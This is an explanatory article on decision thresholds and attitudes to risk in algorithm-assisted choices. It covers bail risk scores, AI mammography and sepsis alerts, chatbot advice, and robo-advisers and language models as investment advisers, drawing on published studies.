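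One display showed students, for each threshold they considered, how likely a product was to be faulty after a red signal and intact after a green one. Students with this display adjusted their thresholds almost perfectly to the share of faulty products, but still too little to the penalties for errors. They lost an average of 8.67 points per product, compared with 11.75 for students without it. In a second experiment, with 57 students, many said they had aimed for about 95% confidence in one kind of result and about 85% in another, a strategy that doesn't require considering the penalties.

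This is stronger evidence about mismatches than the alarm experiment, because the researchers could calculate the right setting for each batch. It suggests an adjustable threshold removes only part of a mismatch. Botzer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Lehto and colleagues, in which people who set their own threshold performed nearly as well as those with an automatic optimal one. But the people who set their own moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time, so good overall results can hide poor adjustment.

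### When it is worse to be wrong against the advice

In these experiments, the penalty for an error was the same whatever the system had recommended. McLaughlin and Spiess's model adds an extra penalty for errors made by going against the advice, so a recommendation changes how a person weighs one kind of error against another as well as what she knows.

Consider a judge who must release or detain a defendant before trial. It costs C_FP to detain someone who would have caused no trouble, and C_FN to release someone who commits a crime. If the tool had recommended detention, the judge also suffers a personal penalty, D, for a release that goes wrong. After such a recommendation, she minimises her own expected cost by detaining the defendant when

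p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN + D).

Suppose she considers the two errors equally bad and gives D twice the weight of either. Her threshold is then 0.50 when the tool recommends release and 0.25 when it recommends detention. The probability p already reflects whatever she learned from the tool, so a recommendation to detain both raises p and lowers her threshold.

McLaughlin and Spiess explain why this penalty may apply mainly to one kind of error. People can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but not how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Similarly, a doctor who orders an unnecessary test may hear little about it, while one who goes against a system's advice and misses a diagnosis could end up in court.

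The same effect can arise without an outside penalty. Suppose the judge compares each result with what would have happened had she followed the advice, and counts losses double because she is loss-averse. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this is equivalent to doubling the cost of every error made against the advice. Her threshold is then 1/3 after a recommendation to detain and 2/3 after a recommendation to release. She would seem to an observer to consider a wrongful release twice as bad as a wrongful detention when advised to detain, and half as bad when advised to release.

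Their worked example shows how much harm this does. The judge and the tool each hold a random number, and the defendant reoffends if the two add up to at least 1. The table again assumes equal error costs, here set at 1, and the judge bears an extra penalty of 2 if a defendant released against the tool's advice reoffends. The average cost covers only the errors, not the judge's penalty.

| What the tool recommends | Extra penalty | Average cost |
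|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 0.250 |
| Detention in half of cases, release in half | no | 0.125 |
| Detention in half of cases, release in half | yes | 0.141 |
| Detention in 44% of cases, release in 56% | yes | 0.139 |
| Detention in 29% of cases, release in 36%, otherwise nothing | yes | 0.089 |

The penalty makes the judge detain too many people. A designer who knows this should have the tool recommend detention less often, but here that change alone brings only a tiny gain. Having the tool make no recommendation in the middle cases brings a much larger gain. Most of that gain would arise even without the penalty, because three messages carry more information than two. The rest arises because the tool puts no pressure on the judge when it makes no recommendation.

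In the example, even advice that carries a penalty is better than none, but it can be worse when the tool is much less accurate than the person. Suppose half of defendants would reoffend, a judge working alone is right in 90% of cases, and the tool is right in 60%. If the penalty for an error against the advice, in either direction, is six times as bad for the judge as the error itself, she does best for herself by always following the tool. She is then right only 60% of the time, so such a tool should make no recommendation.

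A system that gives only a probability doesn't entirely avoid the problem, since a doctor may read a high score as a recommendation to test. McLaughlin and Spiess show that withholding scores near the threshold, where the advice is least useful, can help. If the doctor felt no pressure to follow the scores, withholding them would do nothing but harm, because it discards information.

Some evidence suggests that recommendations influence people beyond the information they carry. McLaughlin and Spiess cite experiments in which people followed an algorithm more closely if they saw its recommendation before forming their own view than if they saw it afterwards. The recommendation carries the same information in either order, so information alone can't explain the difference, though people may be anchoring on the first answer they see. They also cite a 2023 study of bail decisions by Alex Albright,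 which separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk score and found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks.

### Judges and risk scores

Courts provide evidence from people whose decisions have real consequences. Several American states have given judges scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The hope was that judges would decide more uniformly and lock up only the people most likely to commit further crimes (Stevenson and Doleac, 2018).

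In a later study of sentencing, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges used the scores but did not always follow them. An earlier version of the paper, from 2019, reports that people convicted of serious crimes received longer sentences if their scores were high and shorter ones if their scores were low. But judges also departed systematically from the recommendations, and the researchers detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment.

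Some of these departures were due to the defendant's age. According to McLaughlin and Spiess's summary, judges were less willing to accept harsh recommendations for young defendants or lenient recommendations for older ones. Stevenson and Doleac link this to a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for a lighter sentence and suggest that the judges had aims other than preventing crime.

Treating younger and older defendants differently at the same risk score does not necessarily reflect a difference in risk attitude. Suppose a judge imprisons older defendants when the score puts their chance of reoffending above 25%, and younger ones only when it is above 50%. If she aimed only to balance the two errors, she would consider a wrongful release three times as bad as a wrongful imprisonment for an older defendant, and equally bad for a younger one. She might set these thresholds because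 she thinks prison does more harm to the young, which would be a difference in error costs. But she might set the same thresholds because she thinks young people deserve less blame, or that the score overstates their risk.

The lack of measurable benefits is ambiguous for the same reason. If judges wanted only to prevent crime with as little imprisonment as possible, the result would suggest that they used the scores badly or learned little from them. If they also cared about blame, they may have given up some of the benefit on purpose. Court records alone can't show which is true, because nobody has specified a judge's payoffs as an experimenter would.

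Risk scores also don't shift every decision in the same direction. In a 2020 study of pretrial decisions, Imai and colleagues found that judges with access to a risk assessment were generally more lenient towards women and much stricter towards men whom the tool rated as risky, according to McLaughlin and Spiess. If the judges had simply adopted the attitude of a more cautious tool, they would have become stricter with both.

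### Chatbots and willingness to gamble

A conversation with a chatbot could affect people's risk-taking more than a score does, because the chatbot can explain its advice and answer objections. Preliminary evidence comes from a master's dissertation, *AI and Decision-Making Under Risk* (Bagnari de Seabra, 2024), in which 138 people played a game twice, some with help from an AI chatbot and some without. The player chooses how many cards to turn over. Each card adds to the winnings, but the player wins nothing if one of them is the hidden "bomb". Turning over k of n cards yields k × (1 − k/n) on average, which is highest when k is half of n, so a risk-neutral player turns over half the cards and a risk-averse player turns over fewer.

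Among players with the chatbot, 28% made the risk-neutral choice, compared with 6% of those without it. After losing the first round, only players without the chatbot became more cautious. Bagnari de Seabra suggests that the chatbot may have made people feel more confident or less responsible for the result.

The experiment doesn't show which of these happened, or whether the players' preferences changed. A chatbot that works out the best average result might correct a player's arithmetic without changing her attitude to risk, or might persuade her to accept more risk than she wants. To test whether people drift towards a system's attitude, researchers could give them chatbots with different known attitudes, explain the odds to everyone beforehand, and test the players again later without help. The comparison after a loss is also weak evidence. Players who turn over more cards are more likely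 to lose, so the losers in the two groups may have differed from the start.

People may also prefer to keep the final say even when it costs them money. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) uses a bargaining experiment with 243 people to compare an AI that advises, one that coaches and one that acts on the person's behalf. Participants liked the adviser best, but groups earned most when they could delegate. Reluctance to delegate can protect people from a mismatched agent, but it also means they miss the benefits of a good one.

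### Delegating by instruction

People who delegate to a language model usually have to put their attitude to risk into words, if they express it at all. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, studied what happens to individual differences when people write instructions for AI agents. Each participant wrote two prompts, one for an agent buying a used Toyota and one for an agent selling it. The seller could sell elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000, so a deal created $4,000 to divide. If the agents didn't agree, neither side gained anything. Participants could run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting their prompts, and their bonus rose in proportion to what their agents gained.

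The researchers chose these payoffs so that everyone had the same goal and differences in risk aversion would not affect the results. Yet participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, and the content of their prompts explained about 63%. The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* reports that the results varied at least as much as when people bargained directly. Participants' gender and personality helped predict how well their agents did, although the agents had no information about either. Using more capable models made little difference.

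Imas and colleagues attribute part of the variation to "machine fluency", the ability to tell an agent what one wants. Risk attitude may still have played a part, despite the design, because the bonus specifies what each result is worth in money but not how a participant feels about the chance of getting nothing. A cautious person might tell her agent to accept an even split, while a bolder one might tell it to hold out for more and risk losing the deal. With a bonus of at most $4, a standard utility curve would make almost no difference to this choice, but people often avoid even small gambles. To separate caution from poor prompt writing, researchers would need to measure each participant's risk attitude in another task.

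Real instructions leave out even more. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, 69 employees had AI agents trade real goods for them. Claude first asked each employee what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and what other instructions they had. An agent can't tell from a price limit alone how much risk to take. Suppose the owner of a bicycle will accept $50 and has an offer of $60. If her agent asks for $80 instead, it may have a 70% chance of getting it and a 30% chance of losing the buyer. Asking for $80 is worth $56 on average if she gets nothing when the buyer leaves, but $71 if she could then sell the bicycle elsewhere for $50. Even in the second case, she might prefer the certain $60.

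## What happens in medicine when the threshold is fixed in advance?

Someone who writes a prompt for an AI agent can say how much risk to take, but a woman who has a mammogram usually can't. If software reads the image, the developer or the screening service has already chosen the score above which the software recommends further tests, and the same cut-off applies to every woman screened there.

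### The case for asking the patient

Many diagnostic systems compute a probability of disease. The developer can then apply a fixed threshold and hide the number, show the number to the clinician, or combine it with what the patient has said about her priorities. Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel, Abhinav Jha and Anya Plutynski argued against the fixed threshold in 2022 because patients differ in how they view false alarms and missed disease. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article from the institute where Creel was a fellow, contrasts patients who would do anything to avoid a missed cancer with patients who mainly want to stay out of hospital. No single threshold suits both. Paté-Cornell's patient, who declined surgery, was closer to the second kind.

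The four researchers compare six ways to use AI in breast screening, which differ in who makes the recommendation and whether the patient's values affect it.

| Who recommends further tests | Patient's values used | Patient's values not used |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician who sees the AI's probability | favoured | ignores what she wants |
| The AI, but a clinician can overrule it | favoured | ignores what she wants |
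| The AI alone | no human reader | no human reader, and ignores what she wants |

In both favoured pathways, the patient fills in a questionnaire like the ones financial advisers use. It might ask whether she would rather risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumour than risk missing a cancer. In one pathway, the clinician weighs her answers alongside the AI's probability. In the other, the software uses them to set her threshold, and the clinician accepts or overturns its advice.

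*Survey of patient advocacy groups regarding the use of AI* (Birch, Creel and colleagues, 2021) reports the views of members of patient groups linked to three American universities on such arrangements. Most accepted some use of AI, but only alongside a human reader. Most also worried that a person or an algorithm might hide uncertainty about their scan, or deal with it without considering their values. People who join advocacy groups may hold stronger views than other patients. In a later survey reported by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), fewer than 5% of respondents were comfortable with AI alone reading their mammogram. The answers suggest that patients want a say, but they don't show how much patients' thresholds would differ, and the harm from a common threshold depends on the size of that difference.

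Birch and his co-authors admit that their proposal would be hard to carry out. A patient's answer can depend on how the question is worded. Many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis, the detection of disease that would never have harmed them, so they can't weigh it against a missed cancer. Some have no settled preference, and the service still needs a default for them. A model trained on too little data may also give a probability that is too precise, and a range would then better reflect the uncertainty. But if the range is 2% to 8% and the patient's threshold is 5%, it doesn't settle whether she needs more tests.

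Doctors have long had ways to measure such preferences. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes the "standard gamble", in which a person chooses either to live with a health problem or to take a gamble that ends in normal health or death. Suppose a woman would accept a 10% risk of death to avoid the consequences of a missed cancer, and a 0.2% risk to avoid an unnecessary biopsy. A miss is then 50 times as bad for her as a false alarm, and her threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If a differently worded question had led her to say 0.5% for the biopsy, the ratio would be 20 and the threshold nearly 5%. Few people have a firm enough view of such small risks to choose reliably between those two answers.

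### What a common threshold has in its favour

With a common threshold, two women with the same scan get the same advice, whatever mood they were in when they filled in a form. Errors are also easier to trace. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that any trial across several countries should set its threshold once, centrally. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether results differed because of the region or because of local tuning.

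Workload is another reason. Suppose a clinic can see 40 women for every 1,000 it screens. If half of the women choose thresholds that recall 60 per 1,000 and the other half choose thresholds that recall 30, the clinic has to see 45 per 1,000. Some women then wait longer because others are more cautious, and the questionnaires don't account for that delay.

A common threshold may also give clinicians some legal protection. Yu and colleagues note that legal scholars are still working out who is liable when a doctor overrides an AI recommendation because of a patient's values. A doctor who followed a published standard can cite it after a missed cancer, while one who relied on a questionnaire may have to defend the questionnaire too. But a record of the patient's own choice might protect the doctor just as well.

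Tailoring the threshold to each woman may bring little benefit for most. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, 21 Dutch radiologists rated how suspicious 40,829 screening examinations looked. They recalled 2.33% of the women and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000. They would have found substantially fewer cancers with a stricter threshold and relatively few more with a looser one. A woman who dreads a missed cancer might still want that small gain. The shared threshold also depends on where she lives, since five British screening services recalled 4.0% of women in 2015–16.

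### How mammography services choose a threshold

Some evaluators set the threshold with a statistical rule. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* discusses AI systems whose thresholds came from the Youden index, which picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared). This rule implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and that judgment changes with how common cancer is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 women have cancer. Raising sensitivity by one percentage point finds one more woman with the disease, and lowering specificity by one percentage point causes 99 more false alarms. These changes cancel out in the sum, so the index implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 50 of the women had cancer, it would imply that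 a miss is 199 times as bad.

Other services base the threshold on recall rates. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system with a separate threshold for each of five services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). They used past scans to choose the thresholds that caught the most cancers within clinical and practical limits. On the mammograms of 115,973 women, the system found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 6.5% of women, while the first human reader found 7.54 per 1,000 and recalled 5.5%. The system found about two more cancers and raised about eight more false alarms per 1,000 women.

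The researchers then ran the system at 12 screening sites without letting it affect the women's care. It marked 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks, the researchers reset the thresholds, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Nobody had decided that the system should be so cautious. It ranked scans as accurately as before, but the researchers had chosen the first thresholds using scans made years earlier, partly on older machines.

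The review by Ciurescu and colleagues describes an even larger shift in one British programme, where a vendor's preset threshold recalled 48.3% of women. Local calibration cut this to 13.0%, but a software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled the recall rate. The same threshold can therefore imply very different attitudes to risk on different machines.

When Kelly and colleagues reset their thresholds, they aimed to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's and to send fewer than 2.5 times as many cases to arbitration, where further readers decide whether to recall a woman. These are sensible limits on workload and on departures from current practice, but they aren't based on what the women wanted.

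Vendors may also offer a choice of settings. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used a system with four settings in Aberdeen and compared 17 ways to fit it into screening. In the live part of the study, the AI checked the scans of 10,889 women, and radiologists looked again whenever it flagged a scan that routine reading had cleared. This led to 55 more recalls and 11 more cancers found than routine reading alone. The results imply that the next stricter setting would have led to about 45 more recalls and 10 more cancers found, instead of 55 and 11.

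So the more sensitive setting finds one more cancer for about nine more false alarms. Leaving aside the extra reading time, a service should choose it only if it considers a miss at least nine times as bad as a false alarm. A difference of one cancer is far too small for a reliable ratio, but with more data a service could ask the women it screens whether they would accept this trade. De Vries and colleagues did consider women's preferences about AI's role, so they used AI to support the human readers rather than replace them. They suggest that each site choose its workflow according to whether it most wants to find cancers, reduce recalls or save work.

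### What the mammography trials found

Sweden's MASAI trial of 105,934 women, the largest completed randomised trial of AI in mammography, used a threshold to decide how many radiologists should read a scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings.

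*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with ordinary double reading, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. A lower threshold for recall would have caught more cancers but also caused more false alarms. Because the false-alarm rate did not change, the gain came from better detection and not from a different weighing of missed cancers against false alarms.

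The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, which is the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore shows that AI did not make interval cancers much more common, but leaves open whether it made them rarer.

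Elsewhere, Ciurescu and colleagues report that recalls fell by 20% in a Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. They conclude that the effect depends on the threshold and on how readers settle disagreements, not on the algorithm. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, combined 13 studies and found no overall change in recalls or cancers detected. A larger trial has just begun and is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

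Clinicians can also undo much of a threshold's effect. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with the Google system for 45,602 past cases from two NHS centres. Pairs of readers then arbitrated as they would in practice.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers flagged before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
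| Interval cancers recalled after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 4.2% | 3.9% |

The AI's extra caution had largely disappeared after arbitration. The arbitrators saw boxes around suspicious areas but no scores, so they couldn't tell a scan that barely crossed the threshold from one that was far above it. Birch and his co-authors worry about this loss of information. The arbitrators rejected 93 correct recalls by the AI, but they also rejected 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms. In many of the 93 cases the AI had marked the wrong part of the breast, so a score alone would not have prevented all of those rejections. Warren and colleagues nevertheless suggest showing a confidence value for each box.

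These studies show that services set thresholds on the women's behalf and that a change of equipment can alter what a threshold means. Calibration faults caused the sudden jumps in recall. Because people's preferences differ so much, the thresholds probably don't match what some of the women would prefer, but none of the studies compared the thresholds with the trade-offs the women would have chosen.

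### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals use a different kind of threshold to watch for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Software from Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, regularly gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score crosses a cut-off. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* describes a 2021 evaluation of the first version, which found that the software caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. For every 100 patients with sepsis, it therefore missed 67 and raised about 240 false alarms.

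A hospital could not have solved this by weighing missed cases and false alarms differently. A lower cut-off would have caught more cases but raised even more false alarms, and a higher one would have done the reverse. The main fault was that the model predicted sepsis poorly. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was only 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5.

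Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version, so the new model caught the same share of cases with roughly half as many alerts. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

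The cut-off that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If both had used 25, Michigan would have caught less than 60% and Emory more. The same cut-off would therefore have treated patients at the two places differently, which weakens the argument from consistency unless someone first calibrates the scores locally.

Epic recommended a threshold of 25 as a starting point to Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of the model there without showing staff its scores, as reported in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. At that threshold, the model caught 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69 but 35% among those under 34. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, so the gap doesn't necessarily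 mean that anyone valued older patients more.

Tuttle and colleagues also show how much the number of false alarms depends on the method of counting. There were six false alerts for every true one when each hospital stay counted once, and 24 when each prediction counted separately and was right only if sepsis followed within eight hours. Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to spare their staff, but muting after an early false alarm can suppress a later true one. In a simulation, an eight-hour mute lowered the average AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance.

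Even 24 false alerts for each true one might suit a hospital's priorities. If each check takes five minutes, staff spend about two hours for every true alert. That time is well spent if the alert saves a life, but harder to justify if staff already suspected sepsis, or if constant false alarms make them slower to respond, as happened to the students with the hard-to-read gauge. Neither study of the second version measured how staff weigh these trade-offs. Epic's score also isn't a probability, so nobody can work out from the cut-off alone how much worse a missed case is meant to be than a false alarm. The evidence shows that predictions have improved and that scores still need local calibration, but it doesn't show a mismatch of preferences.

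### Chatbots that give medical advice

A chatbot that tells people whether to go to hospital has no cut-off that they can look up. Yu and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy of below-average height who is a borderline candidate for growth hormone. GPT-4's default recommendation here depends on its training, including how people rated its answers, but a user can steer it by asking it to take the view of the doctor, the insurer or the parents. Someone with chest pain is unlikely to tell the chatbot how she weighs a wasted trip against a missed heart attack, so the default matters more to her.

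Counting a chatbot's errors in only one direction can't show whether it has the wrong priorities. Suppose three chatbots each assess 100 emergencies and 100 minor complaints:

| | Emergencies sent to hospital | Minor complaints sent to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 95 | 60 |
| Chatbot B | 60 | 5 |
| Chatbot C | 60 | 60 |

A and B might be equally good at recognising emergencies and differ only in how they weigh the errors. C sends the same share of people with and without emergencies to hospital, so it can't tell the two groups apart, and changing its priorities wouldn't help. The mix of cases also matters. If only 10 of every 1,000 real users have an emergency, A would send nearly 600 people to hospital to catch nine or ten emergencies. A chatbot that errs mostly in one direction may have the right priorities but misjudge the probabilities, so a tester also has to ask for its probability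 estimates, as Yamin and colleagues do.

### How clinicians and patients weigh the two errors

Published examples of fixed thresholds can give the wrong idea of how screening services weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary follow-up. Birch and his co-authors use a 70% probability of cancer as their example, and Stanford HAI suggests 90% or more for a patient who is averse to treatment. A threshold of 90% suits only someone who considers an unnecessary follow-up nine times as bad as a missed cancer. Screening services treat the missed cancer as worse. In the study by Warren and colleagues, 18% of the women recalled by two human readers had cancer. If readers recall the women they think most likely to have it, their threshold is at most 18%, so they treat a missed cancer as at least four and a half times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up.

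Such estimates can mistake a lack of skill for caution. Suppose two radiologists each see 100 patients, 10 of whom have pneumonia. Both consider a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, so both diagnose pneumonia when its probability is above 10%. The first can tell exactly who is ill and diagnoses 10 patients. The second can only divide them into 50 with an 18% chance of pneumonia and 50 with a 2% chance. She diagnoses all 50 in the first group, 41 of them wrongly, and misses one patient in the second. Someone who compared only the number of diagnoses would think her far more cautious than her colleague.

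In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) studied American radiologists diagnosing pneumonia, and separated differences in skill from differences in how they weigh errors. Patients are assigned to radiologists more or less at random, so large differences in diagnoses or misses must come from the radiologists. The model suggests that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, and that this leads the less skilled ones to diagnose more readily. Differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in their decisions.

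Less is known about patients' preferences. Yu and colleagues note that asking each patient takes time, so researchers often survey a sample of the population and apply the average. But an average, like a fixed threshold, can be wrong for the individual. It also leaves out the clinician's skill, which matters for any common rule. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that improving radiologists' skill would do more good than giving them all the same guideline. If a guideline made the second radiologist diagnose only 10 patients, as her colleague does, she would expect to miss about eight of the 10 who were ill.

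## What happens when a system invests or drives on someone's behalf?

The screening service usually chooses the threshold for a woman's mammogram. But an investor can tell an automated adviser how much risk she wants to take, and the driver of a recent Tesla can pick a driving style from a menu. Such a setting removes a mismatch between the user's attitude to risk and the system's only if it captures what the user wants and the system follows it. In driving, other people also bear part of the risk.

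### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

Robo-advisers, which choose investments automatically, spread after the 2008 financial crisis as a cheaper alternative to human advisers. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) describes how they usually work. A client answers online questions about her risk tolerance, her goals, her taxes and how long she will invest. Fixed rules then match her answers to a ready-made portfolio. Some services give each goal its own portfolio, so money for a house deposit can be invested more safely than money for retirement.

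Suppose a questionnaire gives up to 10 points for willingness to take risk and up to 10 for capacity, the ability to absorb a loss. For each point, the adviser puts 5% of the client's money into shares. A retired teacher who enjoys risk but needs the money next year scores 10 for willingness and 2 for capacity. A nervous 30-year-old with a secure job scores 2 for willingness and 10 for capacity. Both total 12 points, so the adviser puts 60% of each client's money into shares, which may be wrong for both. An adviser who used only the lower score, at 10% a point, would put 20% into shares for each of them.

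In the United States, robo-advisers have a fiduciary duty. They must act in the client's interest, and giving suitable advice is a core part of that duty. According to *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026), an adviser must assess both the client's willingness to take risk and their capacity for it, including their resources, time horizon and need for ready cash. MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, similarly requires advisers to ask about a client's knowledge and experience, finances (including ability to bear losses) and objectives (including risk tolerance). A firm could collect all this information and still recommend an unsuitable portfolio if it simply added up points for the client's answers.

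### When markets fall

Clients often fill in questionnaires about how they would react to a loss before they have had a large one. Ross and Lo note that investors overstate their risk tolerance in rising markets and understate it after losses, and that people often answer the same question differently when asked again. *Robo-advising* (2019) also cites evidence that investors' appetite for risk rises and falls with the market. A score from a boom may therefore be a poor guide to whether a client will sell in a crash, although these findings are about answers and preferences and don't come from a direct test of that.

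Suppose an investor with £100,000 gives bold answers in a good year, and her adviser puts 62.5% into shares. Share prices then fall by 40%, which leaves her with £75,000. If she waits and prices recover fully, she gets back to £100,000. If she panics and sells, the £25,000 loss is permanent. With 25% in shares she would have lost £10,000 and might have found it easier to wait. The earlier calculation of what a mismatch costs assumed that investors keep their portfolios, so it understates the cost for someone who sells at the bottom.

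An adviser can also update the client's profile. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (2019) models an adviser that checks in with the client at intervals because her risk aversion changes with age and circumstances. The adviser must also decide whether to follow her current wishes or go against them in the hope of better results. Suppose her risk aversion, γ, is normally 5 but falls to 2.5 in a boom and rises to 10 after a crash. By the earlier formula, her best share in the fund is normally 25%, but 50% in the boom and 12.5% after the crash. An adviser that follows every change will buy after prices have risen and sell after they have fallen, which is right if her preferences really changed but costs her money if she was only excited or frightened.

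*Robo-advising* describes an adviser that learns from the portfolios a client chooses. The paper assumes that stress and passing emotions lead her to make mistakes but that she is right on average, so a single choice is weak evidence of her attitude to risk. If the γ implied by each choice varies around the true value with a standard deviation of 2, the average of 16 independent choices has a standard deviation of 0.5. A client who reviews her portfolio once a year would take 16 years to make that many choices, and her true attitude may have changed by then.

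*PreFER* (2026) proposes a faster method. The adviser recommends an investment, the client scores it, and the adviser revises its estimate of her risk aversion. A recommendation is acceptable once its score passes the client's threshold, even if the adviser hasn't found her exact γ. This makes sense because small errors in γ cost little. The investor with a γ of 5 lost only about £40 a year when her adviser assumed 4. But the method depends on clients giving low scores to portfolios that are too risky for them, which they may not do after a good year.

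### Language models as investment advisers

Industry surveys cited in *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) suggest that over half of adults in the United States and Britain have used language models for personal financial guidance. In 2025, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 investor profiles and found the advice generally suitable (*Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*). Models can also answer a questionnaire as an investor with a given attitude to risk would. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), GPT, Gemini and Llama had average risk scores between 9 and 12 when assigned a risk-averse profile, and between 34 and 39 when assigned the boldest one.

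Ross and Lo examined which client details influence the advice. They invented 1,000 clients whose ages, incomes, savings and debts varied independently, and had four OpenAI models divide each client's money among 20 products. They then fitted a simpler model that predicted the advice from the client's details. The table shows how much the client's stated risk tolerance contributed to the simpler model's prediction of the allocation to shares.

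| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% |

Ross and Lo call this reliance on one or two details "heuristic collapse". They worry that the models respond to a client's willingness to take risks and neglect her capacity to bear losses. If a client calls herself aggressive but needs her savings for a house deposit in two years, an adviser that relies mainly on her description of herself will put too much of her money into shares. Searching the web made portfolios more diversified, but for the three GPT-5.4 models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

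A high percentage doesn't prove that the advice is bad. In the simple portfolio formula, risk aversion is the only thing about the investor that matters, so a perfect adviser would score 100%. Fieberg and colleagues found a similar reliance on stated risk tolerance and, according to Ross and Lo, considered it broadly appropriate. The percentages are averages, which could hide a sensible response to clients who need their money soon. A direct test would look at clients whose willingness to take risk conflicts with their capacity to take it.

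*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* finds that newer models do use the time horizon. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each advised 1,000 invented clients five times, each time choosing a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in shares. Risk tolerance and time horizon had by far the most influence on all three models' choices. The models gave the same answer all five times for 83% to 92% of clients.

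The three models were less consistent with one another, all agreeing on 73% of clients. Claude recommended a riskier portfolio than ChatGPT for 253 clients and a safer one for only three, mostly by choosing 60% in shares where ChatGPT chose 30%. If bonds are as safe as the savings account in the earlier calculation, moving from 30% to 60% costs a client with a γ of 5 the equivalent of £1,200 a year on £100,000, but is worth about £420 a year to a client with a γ of 2. The invented clients' risk tolerance was described only in words, so the experiment can't show which model matched them better.

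The models' advice can differ widely for clients near the boundary between two recommendations. The researchers deliberately chose one such client, a single 45-year-old man with moderate risk tolerance, an income of $300,000 and 30 years to retirement. ChatGPT had an estimated 4% chance of recommending that he hold 90% in shares, compared with 17% for Claude and 37% for Gemini. Claude also recommended more risk for education savings than for retirement savings, while ChatGPT and Gemini recommended less.

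Real users rarely describe themselves so neatly. Choukhmane and colleagues had 1,000 American adults write their own requests for advice, then simulated people following GPT-5.2's answers throughout their lives. Over 99% would own shares, and after age 45 they would gradually reduce the proportion of their savings held in shares. For most respondents, the advice was closer to what economic theory recommends than what they currently do.

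However, the model recommended holding less in shares when women wrote the requests. The researchers added labels such as "I am a man" at random and found that about two-thirds of the difference came from what men and women wrote and a third from the model treating the same request differently depending on the stated gender. In the experiment with invented clients, ChatGPT showed no detectable gender difference and Claude recommended slightly more risk for women. Those prompts always stated a risk tolerance, and a model may rely more on assumptions about groups when the user doesn't state one.

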